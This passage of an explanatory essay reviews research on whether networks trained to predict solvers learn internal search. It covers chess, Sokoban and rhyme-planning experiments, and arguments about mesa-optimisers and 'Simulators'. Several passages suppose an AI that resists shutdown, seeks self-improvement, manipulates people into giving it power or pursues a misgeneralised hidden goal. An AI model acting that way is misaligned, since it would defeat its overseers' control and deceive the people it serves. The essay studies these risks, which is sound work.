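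The result concerns the worst case. Lin and colleagues didn't know whether most texts that are easy to check cause this problem, and they note that the question seems closely related to how hard NP-complete problems are on average.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes models that quickly give the probability of each next symbol but whose most probable complete answer is hard to find. For example, suppose an answer starts with A 60% of the time and then has one of ten equally likely endings. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always has the same ending. Each answer that starts with A has a probability of 6%, so the best single guess starts with B. Such choices can occur at every symbol of a long answer, so a predictor with perfect next-symbol probabilities might still need a long search to name the likeliest answer.

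### Learning from answers and learning from searches

In 2024 several groups compared models that learned only from a solver's answers with models that also learned from how the solver found them. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They created 500,000 four-number problems with targets from 10 to 100. They trained one language model with 250 million parameters on the best solution to each problem, and another of the same size on written records of simple search programs, including their wrong turns. Only about 57% of those records ended in a solution.

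The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, and the one trained on solutions solved 25.73%. Each step has four possible operations, and there are six pairs of numbers to choose from at the first step, three at the second and one at the last, which makes about 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 combinations. A short program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The model trained on solutions failed on three quarters of the new problems because it hadn't learned a good method, even though a fast one exists.

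The model trained on searches also used much more computation on each problem, since its records could be thousands of symbols long, and as long as 60,000 for problems with five numbers. The model did slightly worse than the search programs it had learned from. But after further training that rewarded success, such models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve. In a follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), giving the model the first part of a good solution made it more likely to succeed, much as the informant's note helps the codebreaker.

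Gandhi and colleagues accepted any correct solution, so they measured how well the models solved problems, not how well they predicted a particular solver. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing prediction. Its solver was A\*, a standard search method that, in a maze, next explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. In one experiment, A\* broke ties in a fixed way, and a model had to reproduce its output symbol for symbol. For more than 90% of new mazes, models trained on A\*'s search records did this without a mistake by writing out its search steps, which ran to thousands of symbols.

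Models trained only on A\*'s final routes needed many more examples than models trained on its searches. With 100,000 or fewer, they did much worse, though with enough data they caught up with the weakest of the search-trained models. Their accuracy also fell quickly as the mazes got bigger, even though Lehnert and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at a maze and counted it as solved if any attempt was a shortest route. The search-trained models stayed fairly accurate, including one with only 15 million parameters. Finding the shortest route through a maze is in P, so this drop in accuracy isn't evidence about NP-complete problems.

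The difference was smaller on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Among models with 45 million parameters, those trained on solutions alone found the best plan for 86.8% of 200 new puzzles, while those trained on searches did so for 90.8%. A model with 757 million parameters reached 92.2% after training on solutions alone. So a bigger network made up for the lack of training on searches, at least on puzzles of this size.

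Lehnert and colleagues then had the small model attempt each training puzzle 32 times and trained it further on the shortest successful searches. After three rounds, it found the best plan for 93.7% of the new puzzles, in 26.8% fewer search steps than A\*. This shortcut is real but modest, and the step count leaves out the computation the network does to write each step, which is far more than A\* needs.

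### The same Sudoku in a different order

A Sudoku puzzle normally has exactly one solution, so predicting the solver's answer and solving the puzzle are the same task. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained models with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million puzzles. The models wrote one digit at a time and differed mainly in the order in which they filled the squares.

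A model that filled in the squares from the top left to the bottom right solved 7.2% of new puzzles. One trained on squares in random order solved about 1%. A third, trained on the order in which a solving program had filled in the squares, solved 87.18%. Its training data didn't include the program's reasoning or any failed attempts.

The model that starts at the top left has to predict the digit in the first empty square before filling in any others. That digit may depend on a long chain of deductions, which the model would have to complete in a single pass. In the solving program's order, each digit follows more directly from the digits already in place, so the answer itself serves as the written steps.

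Most of the third model's remaining mistakes came from choosing the wrong square to fill in next. When the solving program supplied the next square each time, the model got 99.02% of the digits right, compared with 94.23% on its own. Adding a little search, by keeping the five most probable partial solutions at each step instead of one, raised the share of puzzles it solved from 87.18% to 94.21%.

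These puzzles were relatively easy. Sudoku on boards of any size is NP-complete, but Shah and colleagues removed every puzzle that their program couldn't solve without guessing, using seven standard techniques that all run in polynomial time. Of the remaining puzzles, the model solved nearly all of the easiest ones, but only about half of those on which another program needed an average of three or more guesses. So the experiment shows that a model can learn efficient techniques when the data presents them in a helpful order, but not that training can replace a search that needs a lot of guessing.

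### Strong chess without looking ahead

The best evidence that training can do some of the search in advance comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million games. At 50 milliseconds per move, this took the equivalent of about 24 years on one computer. They then trained transformers to predict the evaluations.

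A transformer chooses a chess move by evaluating each of the roughly 30 legal moves with one pass and picking the one with the highest value. It doesn't look at the opponent's possible replies. The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it can't have memorised most of them.

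It was still much weaker than the program it had learned from. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between their models and several other programs, some of which could play either with or without search:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | – | 2711 |

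A 412-point difference gives the transformer an expected score of less than 10% against Stockfish. AlphaZero and Leela, which combine a neural network with search, both gained more than 400 points by examining 400 lines of play before each move. Ruoss and colleagues thought even larger models might not close the gap.

Adding layers, which lets the network take more consecutive steps, also helped up to a point. With the number of parameters held fixed, a model with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, one with eight solved 79.5% and one with 16 solved 81.3%. A model with 32 layers did no better than the one with eight.

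A model can play well without reliably predicting Stockfish's moves. A small version of the transformer, with 9 million parameters, solved 83.3% of the puzzles but chose the same move as Stockfish in only 63% of ordinary positions. Many positions have several good moves, so some of these mismatches probably weakened its play very little.

An ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so results about how running time grows with board size don't rule out a network that plays perfectly in one pass. The experiment suggests that a network of practical size can store much of what Stockfish's search finds, but not all of it.

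### Predicting human moves

Human chess players often miss the best move, so a program that finds it may predict them badly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that versions of Stockfish matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time, and that the best version of Leela reached 46%. The paper introduced Maia, a set of networks trained to predict the moves of players at different ratings. Maia does no search, and its most accurate version was right 52.9% of the time. Adding a search of ten lines of play lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

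Jacob, Wu and colleagues showed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) that search can help if it stays close to human play. Their program examined 50 lines of play from each position. It chose which moves to explore by adding each move's estimated value to a bonus, which was larger for moves to which Maia assigned a higher probability. The size of the bonus was adjustable. With a very large bonus the program repeated Maia's prediction, and with a very small one it chose the move with the highest estimated value.

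At the best setting, search raised the accuracy of predictions from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100. A small bonus made predictions worse than Maia's in both groups, especially for the weaker players, where accuracy fell to 47.4%. These results fit the idea that stronger players look further ahead. Search also improved predictions of professional Go moves, from 57.8% to 58.5%. In both games, it improved the probabilities the program gave to different moves, not just its top choice.

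The earlier Maia experiment probably failed because its search gave too little weight to what people tend to play. But even the well-tuned search gained only about one point.

Better training seems to have helped more than search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced a model called Allie, which predicted 55.7% of human moves without search, compared with 51.6% for Maia on the same games. Adding search raised Allie's accuracy only to 55.9%.

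So a trained predictor that does little or no search can be about as good as one that searches, at least for these players. It still gets more than 40% of moves wrong, but more search might not fix most of these mistakes, because two players of the same strength may prefer different moves in the same position.

### Giving a small network more steps

Since 2025 researchers have had some success on hard Sudoku puzzles with very small networks that run many times on their own output. *Less is More* (2025) describes one, the Tiny Recursive Model. Cutting the network from four layers to two, and repeating it more often to keep the total computation about the same, raised its accuracy on the Sudoku-Extreme puzzle set from 79.5% to 87.4%. The paper suggests that the smaller network did better because it was less likely to overfit, or learn details of its training puzzles that don't carry over to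 new ones. Because the total computation hardly changed, this isn't clear evidence that more computation per puzzle helps.

Another network reached 94.2%, but *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) points out that it used about 100 times as much computation as the paper's own network, including up to 35,000 runs on each test puzzle. The 94.2% network also went through its training data 60,000 times, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy came from the extra runs at test time.

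A test score also depends on how closely the test puzzles resemble the training puzzles. *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) started with 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and made 1,000 versions of each by rotating, reflecting and rearranging them. It used 80% of the million versions for training and 20% for testing. Unless the split kept all versions of a puzzle together, a typical test puzzle had about 800 other versions in the training data. A network that had learned to recognise a rotated puzzle could look up the solution, like the predictor with the table of sums.

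In 2024, Shah and colleagues gave 3,000 Sudoku puzzles to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither model solved any. Large language models have improved a lot since then, and a current model that can run code could write a program to solve the puzzles. But in the comparison of twelve models on pairs of similar problems, even the best model still did much worse on the harder, NP-complete ones. That comparison varied the type of problem but not its size, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as the inputs grow.

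### Shortcuts and easy inputs

If a network does well in one pass, training may have found a faster method, or the inputs may never have needed much search. Chess is the clearest example of a faster method. Most of the puzzle positions were new to the transformer, but it still solved about as many as AlphaZero with search, which solved 95.6%. The puzzles in the Sudoku experiment were easy, since a program could solve all of them without guessing.

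Failures are just as hard to interpret. The models trained only on answers did badly at Countdown and on large mazes, though a simple program can solve both quickly. A larger network, more examples or a better order of symbols might have fixed the models' poor results. Such failures show the limits of a training method, not how hard the problem is.

None of these experiments used problems that defeat the best known methods, so they can't show whether training could replace the search on such problems. Yudkowsky's list of factored numbers would be a better test if the numbers were as long as the one Weis factored, which took a ten-day computation even with Claude's help. A network that could name the prime factors of such numbers in one pass would be using a far faster method than any published one.

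## Whether a predictor that succeeds must itself search for a goal

If a network could output the prime factors of a 270-digit number in one pass, something inside it would have to compute them. Some people conclude that a network good enough at predicting problem-solvers would contain a problem-solver, perhaps with a goal of its own, even if its developers only wanted predictions.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made a cautious version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high by a standard represented inside the system. People often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts people probably has to reason about optimisation, and it could probably reuse the same machinery to optimise. A training procedure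 is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it produces is an optimiser too, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", though others call it an inner optimiser.

By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on what happens inside it, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer already did the searching. A network's success at predicting solvers therefore doesn't establish that it is an optimiser, since its computation would also have to be a search. Even then, the search might not serve a goal of the network's own, or one that it would pursue outside the task it learned.

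### A lot of computation need not be a search

When people say that a predictor needs a search comparable to the solver's, "search" can mean any computation that arrives at an acceptable answer. Hubinger and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean going through options and scoring them. The bound t ≥ pT − v sets a minimum number of steps for a predictor, but it doesn't restrict what kind of steps they are.

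Equations joined by exclusive-or are a good example. An exclusive-or of several variables is true if an odd number of them are true. Writing 1 for true, 0 for false and ⊕ for exclusive-or, suppose that

a ⊕ b = 1, b ⊕ c = 0, a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 0.

Combining the first and third equations cancels a and b and leaves c = 1. The second equation then gives b = 1, and the first gives a = 0. With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible answers, but eliminating variables this way takes only about a million operations on single digits and involves no guessing or scoring of answers. A network could use the same elimination to predict the answers of someone who solves such equations, and it would contain no optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

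Harder problems often need both search and direct calculation. The number field sieve is the standard method for factoring numbers as long as the one Weis factored. It searches a vast number of candidates for useful arithmetic relations, rather than trying possible factors one by one, and then combines the relations by solving an enormous system of exclusive-or equations.

The bound does support the claim that, if there is no shortcut, a network can't predict the answers well from stored patterns alone. Training for accuracy therefore favours networks that do some of the computation specific to each problem. But the strength of this pressure depends on how much that computation would reduce the loss, and lines like those on Yudkowsky's list are too rare to contribute much to it.

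Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training might favour a learned search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and there are N tasks that each need a completely different approach. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network for each task separately. It can also spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of optimisation on whatever task it meets. Each task then gets

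(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of x takes 10 bits to build. With five tasks, using all of P for tuning gives each task 200 bits, while using it all for the learned search gives each task 100. With 20 tasks, tuning gives each task only 50 bits and the learned search still gives 100, so more varied tasks favour search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they describe an opposing pressure. A limit on running time favours ready-made rules of thumb over search, because search takes longer. Transformers have a tight limit of this kind when they answer without writing out intermediate steps.

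### Whose goal the search serves

Suppose a network predicts solvers' answers by going through options and scoring them. One line of a document might come from someone who wants numbers that add up to 9, and the next from someone who wants numbers that add up to 30. The network would have to search for a different target on each line and drop it afterwards. A chess player does something similar when she searches for her opponent's best move, the one that would hurt her most, without wanting to lose.

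In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea into a general account of language models in the essay *Simulators*. Janus compares a network trained only to predict text to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike without sharing anyone's aims. Such a network can continue a story about a smuggler by working out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. It can just as easily have the border guards catch the smuggler if the story seems to be going that way. The characters' goals disappear when the scene changes.

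Janus calls the general claim the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them badly or well, up to the limit of the model's own ability. A better predictor can still predict agents that pursue their goals badly.

Janus also argues that this kind of training gives a network no reason to pursue any goal, even accurate prediction. An agent that valued accurate predictions might write text that was easy to continue, try to improve itself, or resist being shut down. But during training the network predicts the next symbol of a text that already exists. Its predictions don't change what comes next, so training never rewards it for influencing anything.

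Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 post that language models are predictors rather than simulators, and a commenter illustrated the difference with hashes. Suppose each line of a document gives the hash of a phrase, followed by the phrase. A person writes such a line by choosing a phrase, computing its hash and writing down both. A network that simulated this person could do the same, but training would penalise it because the hash of its phrase would almost never match the one in the document. If the hash uses 16 characters and the phrase is hard to guess, the best the network can do is give each possible character a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits per character. When a network trained this way writes its own line, it will therefore produce a random string and then a phrase that doesn't match.

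Someone else replied that computing hashes could still help if the phrase was easy to guess. That seems right, but the example shows that a good predictor doesn't need to contain a working copy of the process it predicts. This is an objection to *Simulators* as a description of what networks do internally, though it doesn't affect the point that predicting an agent with a goal is different from having the goal.

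Another participant thought that even an implausibly capable predictor might be harmless, because it would use its abilities only to predict text. They argued that writing something to manipulate people into giving it power would be a prediction error, since nobody whose text it was predicting would have written it. Someone replied that this assumes training has produced what the developers intended. Janus states this assumption openly, applying the account to GPT only "insofar as it is inner-aligned".

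Hubinger and colleagues explain why that assumption could fail. Suppose developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score will be the same either way. Its behavior will differ only when it meets a blue door. Likewise, a low loss on the training text doesn't rule out that a network has some other goal that happened to produce good predictions.

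The bound counts steps regardless of their purpose, so it can't settle whether a successful predictor must search in pursuit of a goal. Finding a search inside the predictor doesn't settle it either. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have coherent goals, but note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

A long plan in a model's output does not necessarily mean that the network has a lasting goal. The plan could continue for thousands of symbols because it is written down in the text, even if the network keeps no goal from one text to the next.

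### How far a learned search would carry over

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect that a network that searches for one kind of answer can also search for others. A network trained on a single long maze could store every turn, but a general method for solving mazes might take less space to describe. If training is biased toward simple programs, it might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze.

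Whether a trained predictor searches for a goal depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions over fast ones, and on whether small adjustments to the parameters can reach a general method. Researchers have looked inside several networks to see what training produces. Only networks trained to predict bear directly on the argument from prediction. A network trained to win a game has been rewarded for pursuing a goal, so finding a search inside it would be less surprising.

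### Inside a predictor of a chess search

The chess program Leela Chess Zero trains its neural network on games it plays against itself, using a search to choose each move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the part of the network that suggests moves learns to predict how often the search visited each one. It is therefore a predictor of a solver, though it also helps that solver.

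In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without the search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has to suggest only the knight move, but if it looks ahead, it should also hold information about the rook's move to h4.

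To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They then copied the network's internal values for one square of the altered position into its processing of the original. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) would typically cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square would cut it only to about 37%.

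A simple classifier that read the network's internal values could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The network was not just recognising positions in which a knight sacrifice tends to be good. But the tests used difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so the results don't establish that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

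Sandmann and colleagues then found that the network often finds the right move in an earlier layer but outputs a different one. They read off its top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and a classifier could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. But the last layers favoured safer moves. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move, although the right move was usually a check or a capture.

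Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's output recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The mistakes were also prediction errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that the network had learned to predict, the search gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. So the network had found the move the search would choose but predicted a different one.

In this case, training to predict a search therefore produced something like a search, but rules of thumb also influenced the output. Other networks may rely almost entirely on rules of thumb. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method.

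### Agents trained to win at Sokoban

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Their developers trained them by rewarding success, not by having them predict a solver, so the results can show that training sometimes produces a planner, but not that training on prediction does.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to read plans from such a network. For each square of the board, the classifiers predicted whether the worker would step onto it and whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions formed a plan that usually linked boxes to targets. The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The plan improved when the network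 had to wait five steps before moving.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the network's plan would change what the worker did. They made 200 levels in which the worker could take a short or a long route, and altered the network's internal values to favour the long one. This worked up to 98.8% of the time, compared with about 30% for random changes of the same size. Redirecting a box worked up to 80.6% of the time.

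Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a similar network to work out how it plans. The network keeps separate maps of the board for each direction of movement. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time, and others stop it at walls. A path that hits an obstacle gets a negative value, which spreads back along the path and removes it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the memory of the 59 maps that held paths lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

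Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that inner optimisers that pursue a goal now demonstrably exist. The network they studied even evaluates paths by a standard that differs slightly from its reward. Its developers deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the values the network gives to paths don't reflect their length. It tends to choose short paths only because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

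By strengthening the weights that extend paths, the researchers also got the network to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The network's method therefore generalizes beyond its training examples. But the method consists of moving values between neighbouring squares, so it is hard to see how the same weights could be used to search for a selection of numbers or a proof.

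### Rhymes that language models plan

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so planning inside them is more relevant to the argument. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes their main example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before starting the second line, it had an internal representation of "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model more often ended the line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and chose different words leading up to it.

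Maar and colleagues note that this evidence came from a few examples in one model whose weights are not public. They tested 23 open models, including some trained only to predict text and others trained further to follow instructions. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's internal values at the end of lines with each rhyme, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding 1.5 times this difference at the end of a new first line usually changed the rhyme of the second line. One model followed a line about a bird's wing with a line ending in "sing", but after the change its second line ended with "bathed in a golden light".

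They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line set up the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, though the effect was weaker in small models and in those without further training.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in Qwen-3 models that had been through further training. Hanna and Ameisen counted something as a plan only if it affected the words leading up to its goal as well as the goal itself. The models met this standard on very short plans. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to expect "accountant" in order to write "an" instead of "a". The largest model they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in over 80% of the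 cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal representation of the expected noun made "an" less likely.

In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme that the larger models aimed for, but the models were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from a line written while aiming for it than from the original line. The two studies used different tests, so both could be right if models prepare for a rhyme only weakly. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model showed clear signs of the coming rhyme at the line break. Those signs come from classifiers, which can detect information that a model doesn't use.

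These plans are also task-specific. Maar and colleagues found that, in four examples, two components of the model Gemma 2 9B accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of changing the rhyme. The same components did little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, first where it is common and useful, instead of developing one mechanism for every task.

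But rhymes may be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found separate internal features for groups of rhyming words, probably because the web contains so much poetry, but no comparable features for types in code or for cooking. Models may plan in those areas in ways this method can't detect.

Finding a rhyme is also much easier than factoring a large number, because a model can recall hundreds of words that rhyme with "wing" without a long search. These experiments therefore can't show what a network would learn if it could predict well only by doing a long search. The chess puzzles come closer to that case, but the network still fails on many positions that a search would solve.

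Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason prediction may be a weak incentive to plan. A model in training that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so its mistake doesn't make the rest of the sentence harder to predict. A model that trains on its own output, however, has to continue from its mistakes. Developers now commonly train language models to predict text first and then reward them for solving problems. If researchers find a general search inside such a model, it may have come mostly from the rewards rather than from the difficulty of predicting problem-solvers.
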